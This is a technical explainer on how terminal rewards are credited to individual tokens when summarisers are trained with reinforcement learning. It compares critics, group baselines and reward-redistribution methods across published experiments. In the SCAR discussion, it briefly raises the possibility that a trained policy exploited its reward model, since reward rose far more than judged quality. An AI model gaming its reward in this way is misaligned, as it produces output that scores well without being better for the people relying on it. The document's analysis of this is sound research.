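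The loss is small for a short summary and severe for a long one. With an uninformative critic, the only surprise comes at EOS, and the first of N tokens receives λ<sup>N−1</sup> of it:

| Tokens in the summary | Share of the final surprise that reaches the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95<sup>19</sup> = 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.95<sup>59</sup> = 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.95<sup>199</sup> ≈ 0.00004 |

An XSum summary is close to the case in the first row. In a summary of several paragraphs, the final reward would have almost no effect on how the model learns to write the opening sentence unless the critic passed the information back. RLEF also normalises the advantages in each batch, but this rescales early and late tokens together, so it doesn't correct the imbalance between them.

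Schulman and colleagues describe λ as a trade-off between noise and bias. At λ = 1, the update is correct on average however bad the critic is, but it is noisy because each token's advantage includes the effects of everything that came later. A lower λ reduces the noise but introduces bias if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias the more serious fault because more samples can reduce noise but not bias.

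GAE is a form of reward shaping. The surprises, or temporal-difference errors, are shaped rewards with the critic as the potential, and λ discounts them further. The translation experiments of Wu and colleagues had no extra discount, equivalent to λ = 1, which helps explain why shaping did so little there.

#### Lambda also slows the critic

The critic has to learn from the same terminal reward. RLEF trains it towards a target built with GAE, so λ also weakens the final reward's effect on the critic's early predictions. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) identified this as one of two faults in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, when it trains models to write long solutions to maths problems. An untrained critic first learns about the last few tokens, then has to use its predictions at later tokens to improve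 those at earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for the critic, which makes its target the final reward, and a lower value such as 0.95 for the policy.

The other fault was the critic's initialisation. Developers often start the critic from the reward model, which has learned to score only finished texts and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The predicted value then rises as the text grows, so every token looks like an improvement, and the earliest tokens accumulate the most undeserved credit. In the paper's experiments, this made the answers much shorter and less accurate. Training the critic before the policy and using separate values of λ raised the score on a maths contest from 5.6 to 49.0.

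RLEF avoided the second fault by starting its critic from the summariser and training it for 5,000 steps before the policy changed. But the experiment shows that a bad critic can shorten texts even when the reward doesn't favour any particular length. A poor critic could therefore have contributed to the collapse in summary length for RLEF's smallest policy.

### What an accurate critic would add

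If the critic were exact, the change in its prediction would be the ideal advantage for each token. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, describe the result as a fixed budget of credit. For every token, including the last, the ideal advantage is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it, and over the whole text these add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n = R - V_1$$

The total credit depends only on the final reward R and the initial expectation V<sub>1</sub>. The critic divides this total among the tokens, and a critic that does this well turns a terminal reward into a dense one without running the classifier again.

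For a pass-or-fail reward, the right division has a simple form. V is then the probability that the text will pass, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show by Bayes' rule that each token a changes the log-odds of passing by

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid \text{prefix, text passes})}{P(a \mid \text{prefix, text fails})}$$

A token should get credit to the extent that it is more common in texts that pass than in texts that fail. "Skelby" is equally common in both, so it gets zero. Suppose the "flood" summary passes 95% of the time and the "storm" summary 5%. The policy chooses "flood" with probability 0.6 and "storm" with probability 0.4, so the chance of passing is 59% just before the tenth word is chosen. That word is "storm" in 3.4% of summaries that pass and 92.7% of those that fail. The logarithm of the ratio of these two percentages is −3.3, which equals the change in log-odds when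 the chance of passing falls from 59% to 5%.

The ideal advantage depends on what the policy is likely to write next, so a word can be penalised even when there is nothing wrong with it. Suppose that after "crossings" the policy ends the sentence half the time, for a reward of −0.05, and otherwise continues with "after a" and a risky choice of cause, for an average reward of −1.23. The expected reward before the eighth word is then −0.64, so ending the sentence gets an advantage of +0.59 and "after" gets −0.59.

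So even with a perfect critic, this policy would learn to leave out causes as well as to prefer "flood" to "storm". The pressure to avoid "after" weakens as "storm" becomes rarer, but by then the policy may have stopped mentioning causes. RLEF's summaries could have lost some of their detail this way, and better credit assignment alone would not have prevented it.

### How well critics do in practice

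Most measurements of critics come from maths, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and the results are discouraging. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated the true chance of success from partial solutions by letting the model finish each one several times, then compared these estimates with the critic's predictions. The critic was biased and barely beat random guessing at choosing between alternative next steps.

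The critic's task is difficult partly because a step often has little effect to detect. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success, and that in one example a single step decided the outcome. A critic can be roughly right about a whole solution and still miss that step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, found a different weakness. Their critic's predictions for right and wrong answers separated only near the end of the text, close to the answer itself. The critic was useful, but it had mostly learned to recognise the outcome shortly before the verifier scored it. As a result, the advantages depended more on a token's position than on its contribution.

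The *TPPO* experiments tested whether a critic's predictions at least rise when a solution improves and fall when it gets worse. At fixed points in each solution, Wang and colleagues compared the change in the critic's prediction with the change in the estimated chance of success. The two had the same sign 50.34% of the time at the start of training and 45.91% at the end, which is no better than chance. In one example, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by nearly 4.

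Very small changes could explain some of these failures, since their signs are hard to estimate. But ordinary critics still got just over 51% of the signs right when the policy was held fixed and only changes larger than the sampling noise were counted.

Wang and colleagues then built a critic around the log-odds formula. It outputs one number per token and adds these up, so each new token adjusts the previous prediction instead of starting a new one. Under the same conditions, it got 53.9% of the signs right. The improvement was small, but policies trained with this critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on maths than policies trained with ordinary PPO. Either slightly better credit makes a large difference over a long solution, or the new critic helps in a way the sign test doesn't measure.

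RLEF's critic had an easier task in some respects, because it handled about 25 tokens rather than thousands and could check each one against the article. Lowering its prediction at "storm" requires much the same skill as the prefix judgements that Harary and colleagues trained MiniTruePrefixes to make. But MiniTruePrefixes learned from labels that located the errors, while RLEF's critic had only the final scores. Roit and colleagues give no figures for the critic's accuracy, so the amount of token-level credit RLEF had is unknown and could be anywhere between that of the good critic and the uninformative critic in the table.

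#### Sampling instead of predicting

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the sampling method they had used to test it. A language model can restart from any prefix, so they had the policy write several continuations of each partial solution and used their average reward as the prediction. This estimate is unbiased but noisy when there are few continuations. The method outperformed PPO on two maths datasets in as little as a third of the time, even though each training step was usually slower.

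The idea should suit entailment rewards well. Every continuation is a finished summary, so a classifier trained on complete sentences could be used to assign credit to individual tokens without ever reading an unfinished sentence. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Four continuations from each of 25 prefixes would mean generating and classifying 100 extra summaries for every summary used in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues reduced the computation by giving all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage, and a summariser could be trained in the same way, with one advantage per phrase.

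### Methods that give all tokens one advantage

Another response to bad critics is to do without them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K texts for the same input and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

GRPO, which several of the methods in earlier sections use, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

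$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{sd}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

RLOO and GRPO both give every token of a text the same advantage. Lambert shows that if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. Lambert also notes that RLOO adds up the KL penalty over the text and includes it in the reward, as RLEF does, while GRPO usually makes it a separate term for each token.

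Comparing summaries within a group can still separate good words from bad ones. Suppose four summaries of the ferry article begin with the same nine words, then three continue with "flood" and one with "storm". Under RLOO, each "flood" summary has an advantage of +0.98 and the "storm" summary has −2.95. For the shared words, including "Skelby", the three pushes up and one push down cancel exactly within a single update, so only the probabilities of the words after the split change.

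Comparing summaries within the group can't separate the words after the split, so "flooded its engine room" gets the same −2.95 as "storm". Summaries also tend to diverge earlier and in several places, so harmless differences are penalised along with harmful ones.

*SPPO* uses a critic to predict the reward only once, from the input, before the model writes anything. The advantage is the final reward minus that prediction, again for every token. This avoids sampling a group, and Wang and colleagues found that a critic with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to train a policy with 7 billion. Predicting how hard a problem is seems much easier than following the progress of a solution.

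Li and colleagues object that such methods dilute the signal. If only a few tokens decide the outcome, the updates to all the others average zero and only add noise. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, agrees that using one advantage for a whole text is a crude approximation, but observes that it works for shorter texts. In the survey, solutions to reasoning tasks start at about 500 tokens, and software agents can produce more than 100,000. A one-sentence summary is far shorter, so it is a favourable case for using a single advantage.

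The standard version of GRPO averages the updates over each text's tokens before combining the texts. If two summaries have equal advantages, each token of a 10-token summary then contributes four times as much to the update as each token of a 40-token summary. Short summaries that pass are therefore reinforced more per token, which could add to the shortening that entailment rewards already encourage. Lambert describes two ways to remove this difference: averaging over all the tokens in the batch, or dividing every text's total by the same fixed length.

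### How much a single verdict can teach

Longer summaries contain more details, and one wrong detail is enough to fail the whole summary. This problem would remain even with λ = 1.

Suppose a summary has m details, each wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A strict judge passes the summary only if every detail is right, which happens with probability 0.8<sup>m</sup>. Even if a given detail is right, the summary still fails if any of the other m − 1 details is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>m−1</sup>.

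| Details | Summaries that pass | Correct details that are in a failed summary | Groups of eight with no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 87% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.6% | 91% |

With five details, a summary fails 59% of the time when a given detail is correct and always fails when that detail is wrong, so the policy can learn the difference from a moderate number of summaries. With twenty details, the rates are 98.6% and 100%, and the policy learns almost entirely from the one summary in 87 that passes.

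A single verdict on the whole summary also carries less information as the summary grows. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and only when both answers are equally likely. The verdict carries 0.91 bits on average for a five-detail summary and 0.09 for a twenty-detail one. Separate verdicts on each detail would carry 3.6 bits in total for the shorter summary and 14.4 for the longer one.

#### When every sample scores the same

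The last column of the table matters because the model learns nothing from a group whose summaries all get the same reward. If all eight summaries fail, or all eight pass, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO that Lambert describes, discards such groups. This avoids wasting updates on them, but the developer still has to generate and judge the summaries.

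More samples would help in that case, since a larger group is more likely to include a pass. But the same problem has a deeper form that sampling can't fix. For a single document, the exact gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - \bar{R})\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where R̄ is the policy's average reward on that document. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|\nabla J\| \le \text{sd}(R) \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

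When the rewards of the policy's own summaries have a small standard deviation, the gradient is also small, even if some other summary would earn a much higher reward.

Suppose imitation has left the summariser with a 99% probability of choosing "storm" and a 1% probability of choosing "flood". The average reward is about −2.97, and the policy could gain almost all of that by switching to "flood". But in a choice between two words, the gradient is proportional to the product of their probabilities, so the policy is slowest to correct the mistakes it is most likely to make. Here the gradient is 24 times smaller than when "storm" has a probability of 40%.

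Moving the penalty from EOS to "storm" wouldn't change this, because the policy has to sample "flood" before it can learn that "flood" is better. More varied sampling helps, and the added contrast between samples may partly explain why higher temperatures raised entailment in RLEF.

#### What a graded reward changes

RLEF's logarithmic reward is finer-grained than a strict pass or fail. Two rejected summaries can score −2 and −5, and the policy can learn from the difference. In the best case, the classifier would treat the details as independent and multiply their probabilities, and the logarithm would turn this product into a sum. Every error would then lower the reward by a similar amount, and fixing one error out of four would always raise the reward.

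The classifier may not behave like this, since its training did not require it to count errors. One clear error may already push its entailment probability close to the minimum, so that a second changes little. The score would then be nearly as coarse as a pass-or-fail verdict.

Graded rewards also cause a problem when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the summaries in a group have an entailment probability of 0.96 and the other half 0.94. The difference is probably meaningless, but after the division the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05. The policy therefore gets a full-sized update from a group it should learn nothing from. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the first group much smaller advantages.

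#### The verdict or its position?

The example with m details makes it possible to compare the cost of having one verdict with the cost of paying it at the end. A useful measure is the share of the variation in the reward that comes from one particular detail, or more exactly the squared correlation between the reward and whether that detail is right. The number of summaries needed to learn about the detail is roughly proportional to the inverse of this share. For a single strict verdict, the share is

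$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^{m-1}}{1 - 0.8^m}$$

If the reward is instead the number of correct details, still given as one total at the end, the share is 1/m. The share is 100% if the judge gives a verdict on each detail and the policy receives that verdict as the reward for that detail alone.

| Reward | 5 details | 20 details |
|---|---|---|
| One strict verdict on the whole summary | 12% | 0.3% |
| Number of correct details, paid at the end | 20% | 5% |
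| Separate verdict credited to each detail | 100% | 100% |

With twenty details, replacing the single verdict with a count raises the share about 17-fold while keeping the reward at EOS. Crediting each detail separately raises it another 20-fold, so the single verdict and its position reduce the share by similar factors. With five details, the two steps raise the share by factors of only 1.6 and 5, so position matters more. Copying the single verdict to every token, or giving it at the first token instead of the last, would not change the top row.

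RLEF's graded reward falls between the first two rows. Its one-sentence summaries also contain much closer to five details than twenty, so even a single score at the end gave the policy a usable signal.

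## What has the sparsity been measured to cost?

The cleanest way to test a terminal reward is to keep each text's total reward the same and change only where in the text the policy receives it. In such tests on Reddit TL;DR, spreading the reward across tokens has produced anything from no measurable gain to a large one. The clearest harm is on long texts, where a terminal reward can make training unstable. But methods that treat the whole text as a single choice have matched or beaten token-level training. All of these experiments rewarded positive sentiment, human preferences or correct answers, not entailment, so they apply to RLEF only by analogy.

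### Sharing the reward by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the attention weights that a reward model already computes. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. The attention weights are the weights in this average, so they are never negative and add up to one. A reward model computes its score at the last token, so the attention weights there roughly indicate which tokens influenced the score.

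Chan and colleagues took these weights from the model's last layer and rescaled them to add up to one over the generated text. If α<sub>n</sub> is the weight of the n-th token and R is the score of the finished text, the reward is

$$r(y_n) = \beta\,\alpha_n R + \begin{cases} (1-\beta)\,R & \text{if } y_n \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With β = 0 this is an ordinary terminal reward, and with β = 1 the attention weights divide the whole reward among the tokens, so the total is R in both cases. The experiments compared this with a terminal reward and with a reward split equally among all tokens, using PPO with the same settings for each method. The table shows the average reward over training, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if it ends at the same level.

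| Task | Terminal | Equal shares | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| TL;DR summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, training with attention shares reached the terminal reward's best score in fewer than half as many steps. The gain depended on how the reward was divided. Equal shares did worse than the terminal reward, and shares based on the policy's attention weights instead of the reward model's roughly matched it. On dialogue, most of the gain came from spreading the reward across tokens, rather than from how it was divided. An automatic judge preferred answers from the model trained with attention shares 69% of the time. On TL;DR, the differences were within the margins of error.

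### Equal shares and long texts

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of length by forcing the film reviews into four ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, runs with a terminal reward became unstable and often lost a good policy after finding it. The runs that didn't fail did about as well as those on short reviews. Every method that spread the reward across tokens stayed stable at every length, including one that split it equally and so gave no information about which tokens helped. Chan and colleagues did not search widely for better settings, so tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

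The setting λ could matter because it controls how much of an unexpected late reward reaches earlier tokens. The experiments used TRL, a software library with a default λ of 0.95, and the listed settings don't include another value. The table assumes a critic that predicts only the average reward still to come at each position, and shows how much of the difference between a text's reward and the average reaches the first token's advantage.

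| Length | Terminal reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 29% | 58% |
| 150 tokens | 0.05% | 13% |

Spreading the reward equally across tokens helps because part of it arrives close to each token, before λ shrinks it. If this is the main reason, setting λ to 1 might help as much as spreading the reward. But this explanation fits slow learning at the start of a long text better than it fits runs that learned and then collapsed.

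### Shares from Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided the reward among pieces of the text using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together. To score a subset of the pieces, it kept those pieces in place, filled the other positions with blanks and ran the reward model on the result. A piece's Shapley value is the change in score from adding it, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added.

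Suppose a preference model scores the "storm" summary of the ferry article at 1. With only the first seven words it scores 3, with only the rest it scores −1, and with everything blank it scores 0. There are two possible orders:

| Order | "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings" | "after a storm flooded its engine room." |
|---|---|---|
| First piece added first | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Second piece added first | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
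| Shapley value | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The two values add up to the summary's score of 1. Unlike an attention share, a Shapley value can be negative even when the total score is positive, so one summary can receive a reward for its opening and a penalty for its ending.

The exact calculation needs a score for every subset. Sixteen tokens have 65,536 subsets, so Cao and colleagues used a parser to group the tokens of TL;DR summaries into phrases. They also used an approximation, the Owen value, which adds or removes whole groups of pieces. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of pieces. On TL;DR, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar, although they ran this comparison only once.

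With a one-billion-parameter policy, the average reward on TL;DR test posts was 4.35 with Shapley shares, 1.60 with a terminal reward and 1.68 with equal shares. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and chose the Shapley-trained policy's summary over the terminal-reward policy's 61.2% of the time. Rewards were also higher with Shapley shares than with a terminal reward on film reviews (9.27 against 6.86) and dialogue (7.31 against 6.93).

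The judge's preference is much weaker than the reward suggests. Preference models are usually trained so that a lead of d points predicts a preference rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

A lead of 2.75 points would predict a win rate of 94%, while a win rate of 61.2% corresponds to a lead of only 0.46 points. The Shapley-trained policy may have learned to exploit its reward model. The set-up also penalised summaries over the length limit, so part of the gap could come from learning to stop in time. Accuracy was one of five criteria in the judge's instructions, but Cao and colleagues did not report it separately, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries became more faithful.

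Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, also tried Shapley values, on dialogue. The test reward was 5.91, against 5.94 for a terminal reward and 6.24 for attention shares. The lack of a gain may be because, unlike *SCAR*, they converted the Shapley values into positive shares, so a phrase that had lowered the score still received a small part of a positive reward. However, judged quality again differed from reward. An automatic judge preferred the Shapley-trained policy's answers to the starting model's 54.0% of the time, against 48.7% for the policy trained on the terminal reward.

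They then searched for the best mixture of a terminal reward and several kinds of share, selecting the mixture with the highest reward on validation prompts. The best mixture reached 6.58. Adding attention shares to the same mixture lowered the result to 5.74, even though the search could have set their weight to zero. They attribute this to running too few trials for the larger search.

### Paying for changes in the score

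*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method Bahdanau and colleagues used for translation, in which each token's reward is the change it causes in the score of the unfinished text. The reward models in *RED* process text from left to right, so one pass over the finished text gives a score for every prefix.

The results on TL;DR ranged from almost no gain to a clear one. The table also lists results from Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues. Each row compares two runs with the same reward model, but scores from different reward models or base models are not comparable.

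| Experiment | Policy | How the reward was spread | Terminal reward | Spread reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Attention | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| | | Equal shares | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Cao and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion | Shapley | 1.60 | 4.35 |
| | | Equal shares | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA, 7 billion | Change in score | 0.218 | 0.222 |
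| | | Attention | 0.218 | 0.151 |
| | LLaMA 3, 8 billion | Change in score | 1.883 | 1.986 |
| | | Attention | 1.883 | 1.682 |
| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Change in score | 0.623 | 1.668 |

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries with those of its starting model. Replacing the terminal reward with rewards for changes in the score raised the win rate from 56.5% to 65.5% for LLaMA and from 61.5% to 67.0% for Qwen2.5. For LLaMA 3 it fell slightly, from 79.0% to 78.5%. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each and a margin of error of up to seven points. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for the rewards.

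The method's benefit may not come from assigning credit accurately. One experiment on a question-answering dataset added random noise to every token's reward and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens, the policy did better than with a terminal reward. This fits the results on long reviews, where spreading the reward in equal shares helped even though it didn't identify which parts of the text had earned it.

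### Why the TL;DR results disagree

On TL;DR, neither of the two experiments that spread the reward evenly detected a difference. Results conflict for shares that carry information. Chan and colleagues found no clear gain from attention shares, and Li and colleagues found that they lowered the reward, while Cao and colleagues found that Shapley shares raised it by 2.75 points. Shapley values may be better at finding the tokens that matter. In an example from *SCAR*, the attention weights put much of the reward on the final full stop, which is close to rewarding only the last token.

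But the experiments differ in almost everything else. Cao and colleagues could not reproduce the summarisation results of Chan and colleagues, so they switched to another implementation, with a smaller policy and a different reward model. Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over training, while Cao and colleagues measured it on test posts at the end. If the terminal-reward run was badly tuned, the gain from Shapley shares would also look larger. It is also hard to judge 1.60 without a score for the starting model.

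There is good reason to suspect such details, because the papers disagree even where they share code. For film reviews and dialogue, Cao and colleagues used the implementation of Chan and colleagues. Yet the comparison between equal shares and a terminal reward came out the opposite way on both tasks:

| Task | Equal shares minus terminal reward, Chan and colleagues | Equal shares minus terminal reward, Cao and colleagues |
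|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.61 | +0.87 |
| Dialogue | +0.66 | −0.76 |

Some of this may come from the difference between average and final reward, and the batch size for film reviews also changed from 16 to 128. Still, differences of less than about one point on these tasks could come from the set-up rather than from where the reward is placed. The gain from Shapley shares on TL;DR is larger, but it was measured in only one set-up.

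### Do the shares keep the same goal?

All these papers argue that redistributing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the arguments differ in strength. *SCAR* gives the simplest proof. If every finished text keeps the same total reward, every policy keeps the same average total reward, so the ranking of policies cannot change. This holds however the reward is divided, whether by attention weights, equal shares or Shapley values.

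Chan and colleagues instead appeal to the shaping theorem, with the potential

$$\Phi(\text{prefix}) = R \sum_{k \le n} \alpha_k$$

A potential has to depend only on the prefix, but both R and the attention weights depend on the finished text. The same nine words, "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a", would have one potential if the summary continued with "flood" and another if it continued with "storm". The theorem therefore doesn't apply to attention shares when the policy samples its texts at random. The conclusion still holds because the totals are equal. This argument also covers β = 1, the one setting that Chan and colleagues exclude from their proof.

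Training may not move towards its goal even if the goal is unchanged. A token's return leaves out the rewards for earlier tokens, because a later token normally can't affect them. But when each token's share of the reward is computed from the finished text, a later token can change the earlier shares, and its return misses that effect.

Suppose a preference model gives the "flood" summary a total of 8 and the "storm" summary a total of 6, and the attention weights divide each total among the summary's words. If "flood" and the words after it receive a quarter of the attention, the return from the tenth word is 2. If "storm" and the words after it receive half, that return is 3. The update would favour "storm", although its total is lower. Keeping a fifth of the reward on the last token would not correct this, since the returns would be 3.2 and 3.6.

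It is unknown how often this happens in practice, but it could be one reason why attention shares did worse than a terminal reward in Li and colleagues' experiments. The difference was large on question answering, where LLaMA's reward was −0.43 with attention shares and 1.46 with a terminal reward. They suggest that attention weights fail to capture which tokens the score depends on, and both explanations may be true.

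*RED* avoids the problem. The score of a prefix depends only on the prefix, so the shaping theorem applies directly. The total changes by the score the reward model gives the prompt alone, but that score is the same for every answer to the prompt.

### Treating the whole text as one choice

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that a method can do well without trying to separate individual tokens. This is evidence against the idea that a terminal reward hurts training because it ignores them. They argued that when the only real reward is for the whole text, the whole text may as well be a single action. In their simplest method, every token has the same advantage, which is the text's reward minus the average reward so far in training.

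They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare its summaries of test posts with reference summaries:

| Method | What the baseline depends on | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The critic's prediction for each prefix | 67.6% |
| Token-level policy gradient | The critic's prediction for each prefix | 70.4% |
| Whole text as one action | Average reward over training | 70.7% |
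| RLOO, two samples | The other summary of the same post | 74.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | The other three summaries of the same post | 77.9% |

With 1,000 test posts, each rate has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the difference between 70.4% and 70.7% is too small to be meaningful. The critic, which was meant to give each token its own baseline, made no detectable difference. RLOO, which compares whole summaries, did best, but it also sampled more summaries of each post, which may account for part of its lead.

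In a separate test on dialogue, the training reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lower values rely more on the critic's predictions, so the critic hurt training more than it helped. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the starting model. After supervised training, their dialogue model gave about 60% of the probability to a single token at most steps and over 90% to the top sixteen. With so few likely tokens, the updates are less noisy than in most reinforcement learning, and using a critic to reduce the noise further doesn't justify the bias it adds.

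The critic may also have affected length. With the same reward model, PPO's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient and 47.2 for the single-action method. PPO also limits the size of its updates, but removing that limit in another test had little effect on the reward, so λ is a likely cause of the shorter answers. This fits what Yuan and colleagues found, that a bad critic can shorten answers.

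These experiments show that a learned critic can be worse than no critic. They don't show that token-level information is useless, because the reward model gave one score per text and so none of the methods received any. Ahmadian and colleagues note that they did not test a version of RLOO with rewards at individual tokens.

### When almost every attempt fails

A strong starting model also produces some successful samples from the beginning. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested training without one. A small transformer with no prior training had to reverse a string made up of two different symbols, and it received a reward only if the whole output was correct. For a string of length ten, random guessing succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

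The paper's method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO), samples several outputs for each input and computes how probable each one should become. If p<sub>i</sub> is the current probability of output i within the group and u<sub>i</sub> is its reward, rescaled within the group, the target is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{u_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{u_j}}$$

Training then moves the policy towards q and stops pushing once it gets there. GRPO instead multiplies each output's update by its advantage and has no such stopping point. This table gives the percentage of outputs with any mistake after training with the terminal reward:

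| Length | TPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 30.0 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 50.4 | over 95 |

PPO went from 12% errors to almost complete failure when the length increased by three symbols. TPO and GRPO sampled eight outputs per input and PPO sampled one, but PPO still failed at length ten when it was given the same total number of samples.

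In another test with strings of length ten, the model received a reward for the proportion of correct symbols, given token by token, and PPO got to 1% of symbols wrong. This is weaker evidence for dense rewards than it appears, because the two tests differed in more than the position of the reward. The dense reward also gave partial credit, so a string with nine correct symbols received most of the maximum, while the terminal reward gave it nothing.

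The harm from a terminal reward also depends on the update rule, since TPO kept the reward at the end and eliminated most of the errors. GRPO's errors also varied with how many times it reused each batch, a setting unrelated to the reward. At length eight with 32 samples per input, GRPO ended with 37.6% errors when it used each batch twice and 1.1% when it used each batch sixteen times.

The advantage was less uniform for language models that already had some ability. Models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters learned to solve school maths problems faster with TPO than with GRPO, but ended at about 85–87% correct with both. On a graph-colouring puzzle, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with TPO. Kaddour did not test summaries or larger models.

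### Length, starting model and critic

These results are more consistent than they first appear. A terminal reward does the most harm when the text is long, when the starting model rarely succeeds, or when training relies on an inaccurate critic. TL;DR summaries are short, and supervised training gives the policy a good start. On that dataset, equal shares made no difference and treating the summary as a single action did no harm.

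Li and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward through shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged, so with an exact critic their rewards would produce the same update as a terminal reward. Any gain from their method therefore comes from compensating for the critic's errors, and it should shrink as the critic improves. Removing the critic, as Ahmadian and colleagues did, also avoids these errors.

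Chan et al. and Koo et al. both report that dense rewards greatly lowered the critic's training loss, which they take as a sign of better predictions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the reward is spread over the text, less of it remains to be predicted as the text grows. With equal shares and λ = 1, the squared error of a critic that predicts only the average for each position would fall to about a third, even if the critic had learned nothing more about the text.

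By these standards, sparse reward was a mild problem for RLEF on XSum. The summaries were single sentences, the classifier already accepted most of the supervised model's summaries, and the critic had trained before the policy did. Moving the reward off the last token would probably have brought a modest gain. Sparsity would be a bigger problem for summaries of several paragraphs, especially with λ at 0.95.

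### What would carry over to an entailment classifier

Giving each token an equal share of the reward would be the easiest to apply, since it needs only the classifier's usual output. But RLEF's entailment reward is never positive, so equal shares would introduce a bias towards shorter summaries. Suppose two summaries share their first nine tokens and both have an entailment reward of −1, but one has 12 tokens and the other 20. At the tenth token, the shorter summary has 25% of its penalty still to come, and the longer one has 55%. An update based on later rewards would therefore favour the shorter summary, even though the totals are the same. Adding a constant to make the rewards positive would favour longer summaries instead.

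Dividing RLEF's reward among the summary's tokens by attention would be technically easy. Chan and colleagues' method requires the policy and the reward model to divide text into the same tokens, and RLEF used T5 for both. The classifier's attention when it outputs "1" or "0" could be rescaled over the summary. But attention doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the score. If half of it fell on "storm", that word would receive half of the −3.00 and the fifteen harmless tokens would share the other half. A classifier may also attend heavily to any name or number it has to check against the article, whether or not the article supports it.

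The method in *RED* would need scores for unfinished summaries, and ordinary entailment classifiers score these poorly. Its results are still encouraging, because its reward models were also trained only on finished texts, and using their prefix scores did no clear harm on TL;DR.

Shapley values depend on how the classifier responds to blanks. If it ignored them, the method would suit faithfulness well. In a summary with one error, the whole penalty would fall on the piece containing it. Now suppose a summary has two errors, either of which is enough to lower the entailment probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Rewarding the change at each prefix would put the whole loss of 2.94 on the first error. Shapley values would give each error half, because each is added before the other in half of the orders.

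In practice, a classifier trained on complete sentences has not learned to ignore gaps. It might reject "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a ____ flooded its engine room" because the sentence is odd, or accept it because nothing in it is false. Cao and colleagues list the need for meaningful scores on partial texts as a limitation of their method. The method still worked even though their reward models had the same problem. But a preference model can give a poor fragment a slightly lower score, while an entailment classifier may swing between near-certain acceptance and near-certain rejection. The logarithm in RLEF's reward would magnify those swings.

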